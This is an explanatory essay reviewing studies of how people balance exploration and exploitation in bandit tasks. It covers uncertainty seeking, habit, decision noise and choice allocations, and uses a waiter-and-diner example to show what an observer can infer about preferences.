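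Two other weaknesses limit what an observer can infer from the study. Another reviewer noted that the forced choices separated reward from uncertainty only for the first few free choices that followed, so the two were partly confounded again by the end of each run of free choices. The task also had no equivalent of the Horizon Task's one-choice games, so a participant's coefficient reflects both her attitude to ambiguity and her directed exploration.

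### Habits that pass for curiosity

When Paunov and colleagues left either repetition or reactions to surprise out of their model, the estimated effect of relative uncertainty grew. The reactions to surprise are a form of "win-stay-lose-shift", the rule of staying with an option after a good result and leaving it after a bad one. Suppose the diner has had good chicken nine times and a dry one last night. Her overall opinion of the chicken should hardly change, and she still rates it above the curry. But the dry chicken annoyed her, so tonight she orders curry. In the record, she has passed over the better dish for one she knows less well, which looks just like directed exploration.

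A good surprise has the opposite effect and makes her stay with the familiar dish. In a task with sudden jumps, the resulting errors probably don't cancel, as some would if good and bad surprises came at random. The worst surprises tend to come when an arm someone has played for a long time drops, and by then she knows very little about the other arm. If she switches, a model without a term for surprise will count the switch as strong evidence of uncertainty seeking. A good surprise also made participants stay more than an equally large bad one made them leave.

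How habit affects the estimate depends on how the analyst sets up the model. In the task of Daw and colleagues, an analyst can mistake habit for avoidance of uncertainty. But each repetition also teaches the participant something about the arm she repeats, so when payoffs are noisy, an analyst could instead mistake habit for an effort to learn about that arm.

Participants also relied more on win-stay-lose-shift when they were more uncertain overall, and when they knew less about the arm they had not just chosen. Their choices followed expected reward no less closely when total uncertainty was high, so this task gave no sign of the random exploration in Gershman's hybrid model. Chakroun and colleagues also found none when they added a term for it. Fan and colleagues did find it in a much larger sample with drifting payoffs, so it remains unclear whether people explore this way when payoffs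 change.

Paunov and colleagues concede that the habits may partly be a product of their learning model. Someone who forgets old payoffs quickly will give last night's chicken too much weight. She would still be choosing by her own value estimate, and an observer would call the choice a habit only if he assumed her memory was perfect.

### Avoiding uncertainty with no reward at stake

In all these bandit tasks, people may avoid a lesser-known option simply because the better-known one pays. Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy removed that motive in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*. Their 194 participants explored four virtual tables, each with two decks of cards. The cards came in two colours, and participants had to learn which deck on each table had more of one colour. On every trial the computer offered two tables, and the participant chose one and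 turned over a card from it. The cards paid nothing. After at least ten trials, a test began at an unpredictable moment, and each correct answer about a deck earned 25 cents.

A chooser with unlimited memory and time should take the table she is less sure about. Participants did so on most trials, but when their total uncertainty about the two tables passed a threshold, they preferred the table they knew better. The threshold averaged 1.28 nats, a unit of uncertainty, compared with 1.39 nats for someone who knows nothing about either table. A participant who was equally unsure about both tables was above the threshold if she was less than about 66 per cent confident of her answer for each. About 22 per cent of trials were above it. The threshold varied between people, but the typical participant both sought and avoided uncertainty within a single round, depending on how much she knew so far.

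Abir and colleagues suggest that avoiding uncertainty reduces mental effort. Switching among several poorly understood options is demanding, and staying with one for a while makes it easier to learn. They could not test this directly by timing decisions, because high uncertainty makes choices harder anyway, but they showed that people who repeated their previous choice, a related tendency, decided faster. Among people equally inclined to approach uncertainty, those who avoided it more had worse test scores. Across all participants, avoidance was associated with better scores, but only because the people who were best at approaching uncertainty also avoided it most when it was high. The worse scores among otherwise similar people are consistent with a strategy that gives up some learning to reduce effort, but they are nearly as consistent with a simple mistake.

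A reviewer raised another limit. Someone who knows almost nothing about either table cannot be much more uncertain about one than the other, so the experiment shows only how people in that state respond to small differences in uncertainty.

Observers often judge how well someone knows an option by counting how often she has chosen it, but this can mislead them about whether she avoids uncertainty. In this experiment, participants tended to choose the table they had already visited more often, so by this measure they appeared to avoid uncertainty. Simulated choosers who sought uncertainty did the same, because they kept returning to the tables that were hardest to learn. Similarly, a waiter who sees a diner order the same soup for the fifth time may be wrong to assume that she knows it well and likes it. If the soup tastes different every night, she may be ordering it because she still can't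 make up her mind about it.

People had no reason to like any of these tables. An observer who applied the Boltzmann model to the exploration phase would still have ranked them, and the ranking would have changed as the round went on.

### Is a taste for uncertainty a preference?

If people differ in how they respond to uncertainty, and those differences persist from week to week, an observer inferring preferences has to decide how to treat them. Liking excludes these responses by definition. But the observer may care about more than liking, and a stable taste for novelty or dislike of uncertainty could be as much a part of what a person wants as her taste for curry.

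There is a good case for respecting it. A diner who is uneasy about unfamiliar food has a worse evening when it arrives, even if it turns out to be delicious. An observer who leaves out her unease will overestimate how good the evening was for her. People also sometimes pay to remove uncertainty, which economists would ordinarily take as evidence of a preference. Paunov and colleagues cite an experiment in which more anxious people gave up more money for information that could not help them choose. Abir and colleagues mention patients who would rather not know a diagnosis, even when knowing would help their treatment. Many people would say that others should honour that wish, at least within limits.

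One reason to subtract the response to uncertainty is that its stability is weak evidence of a preference. The tendency to repeat was more stable (0.66 against 0.49), yet few people would say that they value pressing the same button twice. Another reason is that much of the response to uncertainty is a means to something else. The diner who tries the curry does so to have good dinners over the next three weeks. Abir and colleagues' participants may have stayed with a familiar table only because switching was tiring, and might have chosen differently if they had been given a notebook.

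A drug can also change how people respond to uncertainty. In Chakroun and colleagues' experiment, a single dose of L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, reduced the share of choices classed as directed exploration by 2.8 percentage points compared with placebo. Some readers may give this result little weight, since drugs also change people's appetite without making hunger unreal.

A lean toward or away from uncertainty should count as a preference only if the person would still have it when the information was useless to her and the choice took no effort. The diner's unease on her last night is a preference in this sense. If the lean would disappear, it was a means to something else, and an observer who records it as a preference will keep attributing it to her after she has no more use for it. Neither Paunov and colleagues nor Abir and colleagues ran that comparison. The one-choice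 games of the Horizon Task come closer, but the baseline lean in those games mixes a taste for uncertainty with optimism about unfamiliar machines, and it rose when people played to avoid losses.

In the meantime, an observer does better to estimate the lean separately from how much the diner likes each dish, because he needs to include it when predicting what she will order tonight but exclude it when predicting which dish she will prefer once she knows both.

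### One correction for everyone

Suppose the observer wants to infer only how much each diner likes the dishes. Three diners each expect to enjoy the curry and the chicken equally, and each knows the curry less well. One adds 6 points to the curry because it is less familiar, one adds nothing, and one subtracts 6. All have a noise scale of 8, which the observer knows. He has read about students who seek information, so he subtracts 6 points from the curry's apparent advantage for all three diners.

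| Diner | How often she orders the curry | Inferred advantage without correction | Inferred advantage after subtracting 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks uncertainty | 68% | +6 | 0 |
| Indifferent to it | 50% | 0 | −6 |
| Avoids it | 32% | −6 | −12 |

The true advantage is zero for all three diners. The correction removes the error for the seeker, creates one for the indifferent diner and doubles the one for the avoider. Subtracting the group's average bonus, which is zero, would change nothing, so he would still be wrong about the seeker and the avoider.

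These errors would affect some people more than others. Paunov and colleagues found that people who were more anxious at the time avoided the uncertain arm more (r = −0.32, p = 0.016). This result would be weak on its own, because they tested many such correlations without correcting for the number of tests, but Fan and colleagues also found less directed exploration in people prone to the physical symptoms of anxiety. Wiehler, Chakroun and Peters (2021), in *Attenuated Directed Exploration during Reinforcement Learning in Gambling Disorder*, report less directed exploration in people with a gambling disorder. An observer who applied the same correction to everyone would wrongly conclude that anxious people and problem gamblers especially like the options they already know.

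A separate correction for each person would be better but is hard to obtain. Paunov and colleagues had 512 free choices from each participant in the first session and knew every payoff, yet their estimates predicted the second session only moderately well. The waiter has only 28 dinners to work from and doesn't know how good any of them were. Even a perfect estimate of a diner's average lean toward unfamiliar dishes could have the wrong sign for her first few days, if she is someone who stays with what she knows until the rest of the menu is less confusing.

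## Repeated games and neural networks: how random is random exploration?

A model that accounts for a diner's value estimates, curiosity and habits will still fail to predict some of her orders. Analysts count these failures as decision noise, which measures what the model leaves out and need not be random. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson give the example of someone who avoids a restaurant whenever she sees a former partner going in. She is following a rule, but her choices look erratic to a researcher who doesn't know about the former partner.

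Random exploration raises the same doubt. The extra noise in the long games of the Horizon Task could mean that people choose more randomly when they have time to benefit from it, or that they follow some rule in those games that the fitted model doesn't contain.

### Chance, imprecise learning and missing rules

Suppose the diner has generally rated the chicken above the curry, and tonight she orders the curry. She may still expect to enjoy the chicken more, but have picked the curry because of chance variation at the moment of choosing. Or she may have learned imprecisely. Last night's chicken was as good as ever, but she was tired, registered it as mediocre, and now expects the curry to be better. Or she may order curry whenever it rains.

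The waiter should draw a different conclusion in each case. If chance swayed her choice, tonight's order is poor evidence even of what she believes tonight. If she learned imprecisely, the order accurately reflects her belief, but that belief is a poor guide to what she likes. If she follows the weather, he could predict her order perfectly once he noticed the rain, but he would still have to find out whether curry tastes better to her on wet evenings or she just sits indoors, where curry is at the top of the menu.

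### Playing the same game twice

Wang and Wilson gave people every game twice, which let them detect missing rules without guessing what those rules were. The instructed plays came in the same order and paid the same amounts both times, and several minutes of other games separated the two so that participants would not notice the repetition. A participant whose choice depends only on what she sees on the screen must choose the same machine both times, however complicated her rule is.

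Eighty students took part, and the analysis covers the 65 who were clearly better than chance at finding the better machine by the end of long games. Including the other 15 did not change the main results. Participants played an average of about 154 games, including 65 repeated pairs, in 23 minutes.

To interpret the results we need to know how often a participant would contradict herself if all her noise were chance. Let p be her probability of choosing the machine with the lower observed average in a given game. If chance acts afresh each time, she chooses that machine twice with probability p² and the other one twice with probability (1 − p)². In the remaining cases her choices differ, so

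P(inconsistent) = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.3, the probability that her two choices differ is 0.42. Out of 100 pairs of games, she would on average choose the worse-looking machine twice in 9, once in 42 and never in 49. A participant who also chose it in 30 per cent of games, but by a fixed rule, would choose it twice in 30 pairs and never in the other 70. An observer who counted only how often each participant chose each machine could not tell the two apart.

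Applying the formula to the overall p can give the wrong prediction, because p depends on how far apart the two averages are. Suppose p is 0.1 in half the games, where one machine is far ahead, and 0.5 in the other half, where the machines are nearly level. The overall p is 0.3, which suggests 42 per cent inconsistency, but the correct prediction is the average of 18 and 50 per cent, or 34 per cent. An analyst who used the overall figure would find people more consistent than expected and wrongly infer that they were following a hidden rule. Wang and Wilson therefore calculated the prediction separately for each difference in averages and each information condition. The same calculation correctly predicted the inconsistency of simulated players who had only random noise.

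Real participants contradicted themselves far too often to be following a fixed rule, but less often than pure chance predicts, in both [2 2] games (p < 0.001 at either horizon) and [1 3] games (p < 0.001 with one choice left and p = 0.003 with six). They did so more often with six choices left than with one. A hidden rule that depended only on what was on the screen could not produce that increase, because it would change people's choices in long games without making them less consistent.

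### At least 14 per cent, at most 86

To estimate how much each kind of noise contributes, Wang and Wilson split the noise term of the usual choice model in two:

ΔQ = ΔR + A · ΔI + b + n_det + n_ran

The deterministic noise, n_det, takes the same value in both plays of a repeated game, while the random noise, n_ran, takes a new value each time. As a check, the information bonus was deliberately left out of the model, so the noise terms had to absorb its known effect on choices. The estimate of deterministic noise rose and the estimate of random noise did not change, as should happen if deterministic noise captures rules missing from the model.

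Deterministic noise accounted for 14.25 per cent of the combined variance (95 per cent interval 4.9 to 28.8). Wang and Wilson describe this as a lower bound on the share determined by what is on the screen, and the remaining 86 per cent as an upper bound on the random share. But 14 per cent is only the best estimate of the lower bound, and the data are also compatible with 5 per cent.

The estimate of 14 per cent for the deterministic share may also be too low. When Wang and Wilson simulated players with known amounts of noise and fitted the model to them, it recovered the random noise almost exactly but underestimated the standard deviation of the deterministic noise by about 32 per cent. Dividing the estimated standard deviation by 0.68 as a crude correction raises the deterministic share to about 26 per cent.

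Even so, finding all these hidden rules would not help an observer much. Removing 14 per cent of the noise variance reduces the standard deviation of the noise by about 7 per cent, and removing 26 per cent reduces it by about 14 per cent.

"Random" here covers everything that can differ between two plays of the same game, including where a participant was looking, whether she was fidgeting, and what had happened in the previous game. If she decided halfway through the session to be more adventurous, her changed choices count as random too. So does imprecise learning, if the imprecision differs from one play to the next. The experiment therefore limits how much can be explained by rules that depend on what the screen shows, but it cannot separate chance at the moment of choice from errors in working out which machine is better. A participant who recognised a repeated game and copied her earlier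 choice would make choices look less random, but this was probably rare because several minutes of similar games came in between.

Both kinds of noise grew with the horizon, and in roughly the same proportion. The standard deviation of the random noise rose by 7.1 points and that of the deterministic noise by 2.6. It would be odd for people to adjust a hidden rule and a source of chance by the same factor, unless one change lay behind both. Wang and Wilson suggest that participants give payoffs less weight when they have more choices left. Call that weight w, so that the value difference becomes

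w · ΔR + A · ΔI + b + n_det + n_ran

Dividing every term by w doesn't change which machine scores higher, and it restores the usual form of the model, with both noises divided by w. If w falls from 1 to ½, both noises appear to double, although neither has changed.

In Wang and Wilson's equations, the bonus A is also divided by w, though they do not pursue this. Someone who favoured the lesser-known machine by 4 points in short games would seem to favour it by 8 in long ones merely because she cared half as much about the payoffs. Measured directed exploration could therefore partly reflect the same change in w. That change is unlikely to account for most of it, because Sadeghiyeh and colleagues' students chose the lesser-known machine only 51.5 per cent of the time in one-choice games, and doubling such a slight preference would still leave it slight.

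### Asking neural networks to find the pattern

Repeating a game cannot reveal rules that span several games. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for missing rules with neural networks instead. They pooled earlier Horizon Task data from 1,392 people, who had played 169,376 games, and trained the networks to predict the first free choice. A neural network is a flexible formula with many more adjustable numbers than the simple choice model, which has three (a bonus, a side bias and a noise scale). It can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write into a model.

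Luo and colleagues reasoned that if people follow hidden rules in long games, networks should improve predictions more for long games than for short ones, narrowing the gap in predictability between the two. They tried seven kinds of network, training each on 80 per cent of the games, using another 10 per cent to decide when to stop training, and testing on the last 10 per cent.

With each participant's identity as an input, all seven fitted better than the simple model. On a scale where 0 means no better than a constant guess and 1 means perfect prediction, the simple model scored 0.217 and the networks between 0.312 and 0.385. In more familiar terms, the simple model gave a typical probability of 58 per cent to the choice that the participant actually made, and the best network gave it 65 per cent. (These are geometric means.)

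But the gap between short and long games remained:

| Correct predictions | Simple model, one choice left | Simple model, six choices left | Networks, one choice left | Networks, six choices left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants pooled | 80.7% | 73.2% | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Allowing for who was playing | 79.9% | 73.7% | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| First game only | 88.1% | 76.7% | 82.8% | 75.3% |
| With history from earlier games | | | 78.4% | 73.0% |

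In the top row, the networks had no information about who was playing, and they predicted choices no better than a formula with three adjustable numbers, despite training on well over a hundred thousand games. If most people shared some hidden rule about the instructed payoffs, the networks should have found at least part of it. This result is consistent with the small deterministic share in the repeated games.

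The networks' advantage of about 2 percentage points at either horizon appears in the second row, where their input identifies the participant. Some of that advantage may not come from hidden rules. The average participant played about 120 games, so the simple model had roughly 50 games per horizon to estimate each person's bonus, bias and noise. Fitting it to each person separately was hardly better than fitting it to everyone at once, which suggests that the individual estimates were rough. A network can supplement its limited data on one person with patterns learned from the other 1,391.

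The other two rows are weaker evidence. Luo and colleagues looked at first games to see whether the gap develops as people get used to the task, and they conclude that it is there from the start. But a tenth of 1,392 first games is about 139, so each percentage is based on roughly 70 choices, and a gap of 7.5 points between two groups of that size could easily be chance. The networks also did worse than the simple model in those games. The gap was smaller for the networks mainly because they predicted short games less well, so it isn't evidence that they found a pattern in the long ones.

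For the history analysis, the networks carried information from one game to the next, but they received only the instructed plays of earlier games, not the participant's free choices or their outcomes. If a participant tried the left machine because the right one had given a low reward at the end of the last game, her choice would still appear random in this analysis. The repeated-games experiment could not detect rules of this kind either, so neither study has ruled them out.

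### What failing to predict can prove

Failure to predict shows only that a particular method, given certain inputs and a certain amount of data, did not find a pattern. For example, a network that received the digits of π one at a time would predict the next digit no better than chance, although a fixed rule produces every digit. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its discussion, where Luo and colleagues write that the remaining gap does not by itself establish irreducible chance. They list gaze, small movements, attention and boredom among the things that nobody measured.

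Their results are still useful evidence against the explanation that the extra noise in long games exists only because the standard model is too simple. Defending that explanation now requires a rule that depends on something outside the current game's payoffs, or one so specific to each person that 50 games are too few to learn it. Such rules are possible, but Wang and Wilson's participants changed their minds often enough that the rules would have to depend on something that differed between the two plays.

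Luo and colleagues also found that the six free choices in each long game became easier to predict towards the end, as they should if variability serves exploration. The pattern could also arise because most participants have found the better machine by the fifth or sixth choice and stay with it. The last choice was still harder to predict than the only choice of a short game, but the network making the predictions was given only the four instructed plays and its own predictions of what came next, not the payoffs the participant had since received.

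An observer who wants to know what someone values may not need to know whether the remaining variability comes from chance or from a rule he can't discover. If he can't measure the diner's attention or boredom, he has to treat their effects as noise. The distinction matters when he is deciding whether to collect more data, because a better camera might help him explain variability caused by boredom, but not variability due to chance.

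### Weak evidence or a hasty decision

If much of the variability does arise at the moment of choice, it could come from several places in the decision. The drift diffusion model describes a decision as a tug of war that unfolds over time. Evidence for the two options accumulates from moment to moment, with a steady pull towards the better one and random jolts in both directions, until the total reaches a threshold on one side. If k is the pull per point of payoff difference, s² the variance of the jolts and h the distance from the start to either threshold, then with no bias the better-looking option wins with probability

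P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 · k · h · ΔR / s²))

This is the choice curve of the Horizon Task again, with a noise scale of

σ = s² / (2 · k · h)

σ doubles if the variance of the jolts doubles, the pull halves or the threshold halves, so an analyst who has only the choices cannot tell which happened. Response times help, because a lower threshold makes decisions faster by giving the total less far to go, whereas a weaker pull makes them slower. Even then, the analyst can estimate only the signal-to-noise ratio, not the signal and the noise separately.

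*The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* applied this model to the Horizon Task and found that the horizon changed young adults' variability mainly through the signal-to-noise ratio. Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, found the same in 141 people aged 18 to 30, whom they compared with 157 people aged 65 to 74.

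The younger group also lowered their thresholds in long games. One worry about the original experiment was that people might take less care over a choice when five more are coming. Young adults do seem to take a little less care, but the weaker signal accounts for most of their extra noise.

Older adults did less random exploration than younger adults. The two groups had about the same decision noise with one choice left, but older adults' noise rose less when they had six. The difference between the groups in long games was clear in [1 3] games (p = 0.004) and doubtful in [2 2] games. For the [2 2] games, Phelps and colleagues report p = 0.038, but their t of 1.86 would give about 0.06 in an ordinary two-sided test. Older adults also had a smaller information bonus at both horizons.

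The response times suggest that the older group chose more steadily because they had higher thresholds, not because they perceived the difference in payoffs more clearly. Their signal-to-noise ratio for payoffs was lower than the younger group's in short games and about the same in long ones. They did not lower their thresholds when the horizon was long. Phelps and colleagues calculated that if older adults kept their own signal but adopted the younger group's thresholds, their decision noise would rise by 18.5 per cent in short games and 29.4 per cent in long ones.

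Phelps and colleagues suggest that the higher thresholds compensate for the weaker signal. Within the groups, however, people with weaker signals did not have higher thresholds, so compensation may describe the two groups' averages but not individuals. The older participants also had about three more years of education, and comparing people of different ages at one time cannot show that anyone changed with age.

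An observer who ignores thresholds can mistake caution for a strong preference. For example, an older diner with a noise scale of 8, who expects to enjoy the chicken 10 points more than the curry, orders the chicken 78 per cent of the time. If she decided as hastily as a younger diner, her noise scale would rise by 29.4 per cent to about 10.4, and she would order it 72 per cent of the time. A waiter who still assumed a scale of 8 would estimate her preference at 7.7 points. Unlike someone who reads the orders later, he can see how long she looks at the menu. A quick order is weaker evidence of her preference if she hurried, but stronger evidence if one dish was far ahead, so he would need to compare her decision times over many evenings.

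### Learning that goes wrong

The drift diffusion model places the noise in the decision. People might instead make errors earlier, when they update their value estimates, and then choose whichever option looks best. The strongest version of this view is that most choices of an apparently worse option come from noisy learning and have little to do with exploration. A task that shows what both options paid each time is a good test, because participants learn nothing extra by choosing one over the other, so any remaining variability in their choices cannot be exploration.

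An experiment described in the review *Noise in Cognition* gives reason to expect errors of this kind. People combined several visual cues into one judgement, and noise that entered after each cue and built up over the sequence accounted for almost all of their departures from ideal performance. According to the review, fixed but inefficient calculations might also explain these departures.

Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023), in *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, separated noisy learning from noisy choice in a two-armed bandit. They kept 154 of the 200 people they recruited, then repeated the whole study with a second sample, keeping 142 of 200. Everyone played under three conditions: a baseline, one with more variable payoffs around a fixed average, and a volatile one in which the averages changed.

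Their model starts from a Kalman filter and adds a random error to each update. The error is larger when the payoff is more surprising, so someone who expected 50 points and got 80 makes a larger error than someone who expected 50 and got 52. The model also includes ordinary decision noise, which is independent for each choice. An analyst can distinguish the two because a learning error stays in the value estimate and affects later choices until new payoffs correct it. Versions of the model with only one kind of noise fitted worse in every condition.

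People with more decision noise chose the better arm less often, as did people with more learning noise (correlations of −0.38 and −0.18). But those with more decision noise switched between arms much more (0.71), while those with more learning noise switched slightly less (−0.14). The people with more learning noise stuck with the wrong arm because they had come to believe it was the right one.

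When the averages changed, participants chose more variably but learned more precisely. The rise in decision noise was unrelated to the fall in learning noise across participants. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that exploration has little to do with variable choice. In a volatile setting, new information is worth more and mistakes in learning from it do more harm, so a sensible person would both vary their choices more and learn more precisely.

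The separation depends on the model, which has no term for repeating the last choice. Habit also makes people stay with an arm that has stopped giving rewards, so some of what Lee and colleagues count as noisy learning could be habit.

Noisy learning alone also does not easily explain behavior in the Horizon Task. A participant sees the same four instructed plays whether one choice follows or six, so she has no obvious reason to misjudge the payoffs more in long games. Wang and Wilson mention a more promising version, in which the errors lie in planning. With one choice left, she only has to compare two averages, but with six she has to work out what she might learn from each machine and how she would use it, which is much harder to get right. On this account, she is trying to pick the best option overall, and what researchers call random exploration is partly the result of planning errors.

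### Scattered orders and runs of orders

Over 28 dinners, two diners each order the chicken 18 times and the curry 10 times. Both would enjoy the chicken more if they judged it correctly. With a noise scale of 8, the waiter's formula gives the same result for both diners: 8 · ln(18/10), or 4.7 points in favour of the chicken.

One of them explores at random, and her ten curries are scattered over the month. On each of those evenings she expected to enjoy the chicken more but ordered the curry anyway. A single order is only weak evidence of what she believed that night, but the randomness is independent from one evening to the next, so the total is informative and becomes more so with every dinner.

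The other is a noisy learner. On her fifth evening she misjudged a good chicken dish, and she ordered curry for the next ten nights, until a friend let her taste his chicken. All ten orders matched her belief, but they repeated a single mistake, so they contain little more information about her liking than one order would. If the waiter had watched only those ten days, he would have been very confident that she preferred curry. If misjudgements typically last a week, a month of dinners gives him about four independent readings of her taste rather than 28.

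He can therefore learn things from the pattern of her orders that he can't learn from the totals. Scattered departures from the usual dish suggest noise at the moment of choice, and long runs suggest that her beliefs have shifted. But habit or a real change in taste can also cause runs, and directed exploration can produce a short one if she needs several plates to make up her mind.

He could also mention that she seemed to love the chicken on Monday. If she is a noisy learner, this gives her a reason to reconsider, because it corrects her estimate of how good the chicken is. A random explorer already agrees with him and may order the curry anyway.

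## Asking people to commit: do varied choices show preference or exploration?

The waiter could also ask the diner to order all her remaining dinners tonight, with no changes allowed. She would then have no reason to try a dish just to learn about it, because she couldn't use what she learned to change a later order. If she was about to order the curry but chooses chicken for every night when she hears the list is final, she probably wanted the curry in order to learn about it.

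Psychologists have used this kind of commitment in a dispute about choice frequencies. In many experiments, people choose repeatedly among options and see what they pay, and researchers treat each option's share of the choices as a measure of how much people prefer it. Critics object that the shares also reflect exploration and a search for patterns in the payoffs. The objection has some merit because people rarely settle on one option completely. Ashby, Konstantinidis and Yechiam (2017), in *Choice in experiential learning*, cite an experiment in which one option always paid 11 points and the other always paid 10. After 200 trials, people still sometimes chose the worse option.

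### A hundred choices in advance

In their first study, Ashby and colleagues had 102 people play four games online, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 options. The best option in every game paid 60 or 70 points with equal probability, an average of 65. The other option in the two-option game paid 100 points a fifth of the time and 30 otherwise, an average of 44. Participants had to learn these payoffs by choosing, and saw only what their chosen option paid.

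After making 100 choices in a game, participants allocated another 100 among the same options, for example 80 to one and 20 to another. The allocation earned them real money, but they never saw its outcomes and could not control the order in which the computer played their choices.

Participants learned nothing from the allocation, so they had no reason to add an information bonus, just as in the one-choice games of the Horizon Task. They also couldn't use the allocation to exploit a pattern, such as switching to the risky option when it seemed due for a win. Momentary slips should matter much less too, because an allocation is one considered decision instead of 100 quick ones. A participant who had varied her choices only to explore, or only through inattention, should now allocate all 100 choices to one option.

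Participants spread their choices over several options in 46 per cent of allocations (95 per cent interval 38 to 54). The best option got the largest share in 87 per cent of these, so participants weren't spreading their choices blindly. Those who had varied their last 16 choices in a game spread 69 per cent of their allocations, compared with 27 per cent for those who had stuck to one option.

Ashby and colleagues also report average correlations of 0.75 to 0.90 between an option's share of the choices and its share of the allocation. These are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers calculated them for each participant across the options. If someone divides her choices among four options 70, 10, 10 and 10, and then allocates 100, 0, 0 and 0, her correlation is 1, although all the variety has gone. A high correlation shows that people kept the same favourite, but not that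 they would have kept choosing the other options. The comparison of 69 with 27 per cent is better evidence of whether they would.

### When there is nothing left to explore

In the second study, 585 new people played one game each. After every choice, they saw what all the options had paid, including those they had not chosen. The researchers also told them that the options would never change. Participants therefore didn't need to choose an option to learn about it or to check whether it had improved.

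Participants still varied their late choices, and 71 per cent spread their allocations. If exploration had caused most of the variety, that variety should have largely disappeared. Participants who had varied their last 16 choices were also still more likely to spread their allocations (85 per cent) than those who had not (48 per cent).

Participants then said which option paid most on average, if any did, and rated their confidence on a slider from 0 to 1,000. Overall, 92 per cent thought one option was best and 72 per cent correctly identified the best option, though only 53 per cent did so with 16 options. Confidence averaged 713, and only a quarter of participants rated theirs at 900 or more. More confident participants chose from fewer options in their last 16 choices, although this relationship was only marginally significant in the eight-option game. They were also less likely to spread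 their allocations (p = 0.005).

Ashby and colleagues conclude that late variety reflects exploration less than doubt about which option is better. The evidence against exploration is strong, because variety persisted when information was free, carried over to allocations from which people could learn nothing, and was greater among people who felt less sure. Pattern seeking also seemed unpopular, since only about a tenth of participants said people should choose according to patterns in the payoffs.

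These findings are compatible with those from the Horizon Task, which measures exploration at the first free choice, when people can still use what they learn, whereas Ashby and colleagues measured variety at the end of 100 choices. An observer who accepts both results should suspect that a newcomer varies her choices out of curiosity and that someone with long experience does so out of doubt.

Arts, Ong and Qiu (2024), in *Measuring decision confidence*, provide separate evidence that people express doubt by dividing their choices. Their participants faced a lottery and a sure payment, and set the probability of receiving each. These probabilities corresponded well with how confident participants said they were. Unlike participants in the 2017 studies, who were unsure which option paid more, they had no payoff history to learn from and were unsure which option they preferred.

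### How much doubt explains

Confidence explains only part of the spreading. In the fitted model, each extra point of confidence lowers the log odds of spreading an allocation by about 0.002, so raising confidence from the average of 713 to the maximum of 1,000 would reduce the share of spread allocations from 71 per cent to about 58 per cent. The total effect of confidence may be larger, because the model also includes late variety and stated strategy, which could depend on confidence. Still, many people would apparently have spread their allocations even if they had been certain which option was best.

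In the second study, nearly half of the participants who had chosen a single option 16 times in a row went on to spread their allocations. The instructions asked how they would like to distribute 100 choices, and some may have taken this as a hint to spread them across the options. When the researchers later asked which allocation would earn the most, over half of participants said to put everything on the best-paying option, but 57 per cent of those who gave this answer had just allocated their own 100 choices differently.

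Mistakes also cost little money. At 250 points to the cent, a person who switched 30 of their 100 choices in the two-option game from the better option to the worse one would lose about 2.6 cents.

Women spread their allocations more often than men (62 versus 39 per cent in the first study, 79 versus 60 per cent in the second), but their late choices were no more varied. The two measures are therefore not interchangeable, since an observer who relied on allocations would report a sex difference that does not appear in the choices.

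Showing every payoff meant that participants no longer had to explore, but it also meant that they often saw what they had missed. In the 16-option game, eight options were risky, and each had a 20 per cent chance of a payoff higher than any safe option could give. If the draws were independent, at least one risky option beat all the safe ones in 83 per cent of rounds. Ashby and colleagues suggest that seeing these missed payoffs may have led people to chase high payoffs, or made them less sure which option was best. They also note that participants in the first study had more practice, which could explain why fewer of them spread their allocations.

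### Hedging, matching and patterns

Doubt by itself is not a reason to spread an allocation. If a participant gives a share x of her 100 choices to option A and the rest to option B, she expects to earn

100 · [x · Q(A) + (1 − x) · Q(B)]

where Q is her value estimate. This is a straight line in x, so she maximises her expected earnings by giving everything to whichever option she rates higher, even if she rates it only slightly higher and is unsure of both.

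She might still hedge. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that A gives 21 points more per choice than B, and thinks that otherwise B gives 21 more than A. If she puts all 100 choices on A, she has a 20 per cent chance of missing out on 2,100 points, an average loss of 420. If she allocates 80 to A and 20 to B, she loses 420 points if A is better and 1,680 if B is better, an average of 672. Splitting her choices reduces her largest possible loss from 2,100 points to 1,680, but raises her average loss by 252. Someone with the same beliefs who didn't mind risk would put all 100 on A, so her split reflects her dislike of risk as well as her uncertainty about which option is better.

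People may also spread their choices because it feels safe. *The perceived diversity heuristic* (2009) proposes that people judge the risk of a collection of prospects by how diverse it looks, which can lead them to diversify too much.

A participant with no doubt could produce the same 80–20 split. In the first study's two-option game, the safe option paid more than the risky one in 80 per cent of rounds. Someone who knew this might choose the safe option 80 times out of 100, which is called probability matching, although choosing it every time would earn more. *The smart potential behind probability matching* (Gaissmaier and Schooler, 2008) discusses the view that matching comes from looking for patterns even in random sequences. A matcher would choose in roughly the same proportions before and during the allocation, as a hedger might.

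In *Perceived patterns in decisions from experience and their influence on choice variability*, Plonsky and Teodorescu (2020) argued that responses to perceived patterns drive people's choices and can then influence their allocations. A participant who thinks she has seen the risky option pay out in streaks may want to keep some choices on it, even though she can no longer time them. Their evidence was an experiment in which patterns in the outcomes affected later allocations, along with signs of "wavy recency" in the 2017 data. In wavy recency, a good payoff can make people less likely to choose an option in the short term, as if they thought it had used up its luck, although good payoffs make them choose it more in the long run.

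In *Choice rates are independent from perceived patterns (when patterns are not obvious)*, Yechiam, Ashby and Konstantinidis (2020) replied that their data contain no significant wavy recency. They found that people tended to return to options that had just given a good outcome, but this tendency correlated only very weakly with overall choice rates. They also objected that the new experiment had changed both the pattern of outcomes and how often outcomes were relatively good or bad, so either change could have affected the allocations. The reply weakens the evidence for pattern seeking in the original studies, but it does not show that patterns have no influence on allocations.

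### Doubt about payoffs is not a liking

Ashby and colleagues defend choice rates as a measure of relative preference. This is reasonable if a preference is whatever a person would commit to, given what she knows and how sure she is. But someone who splits her choices 80–20 doesn't necessarily like the worse option a quarter as much as the better one, or at all. Participants earned money for points, and few people would rather have 44 points than 65. Some may have enjoyed the gamble, but the confidence ratings suggest that many weren't sure which option paid more.

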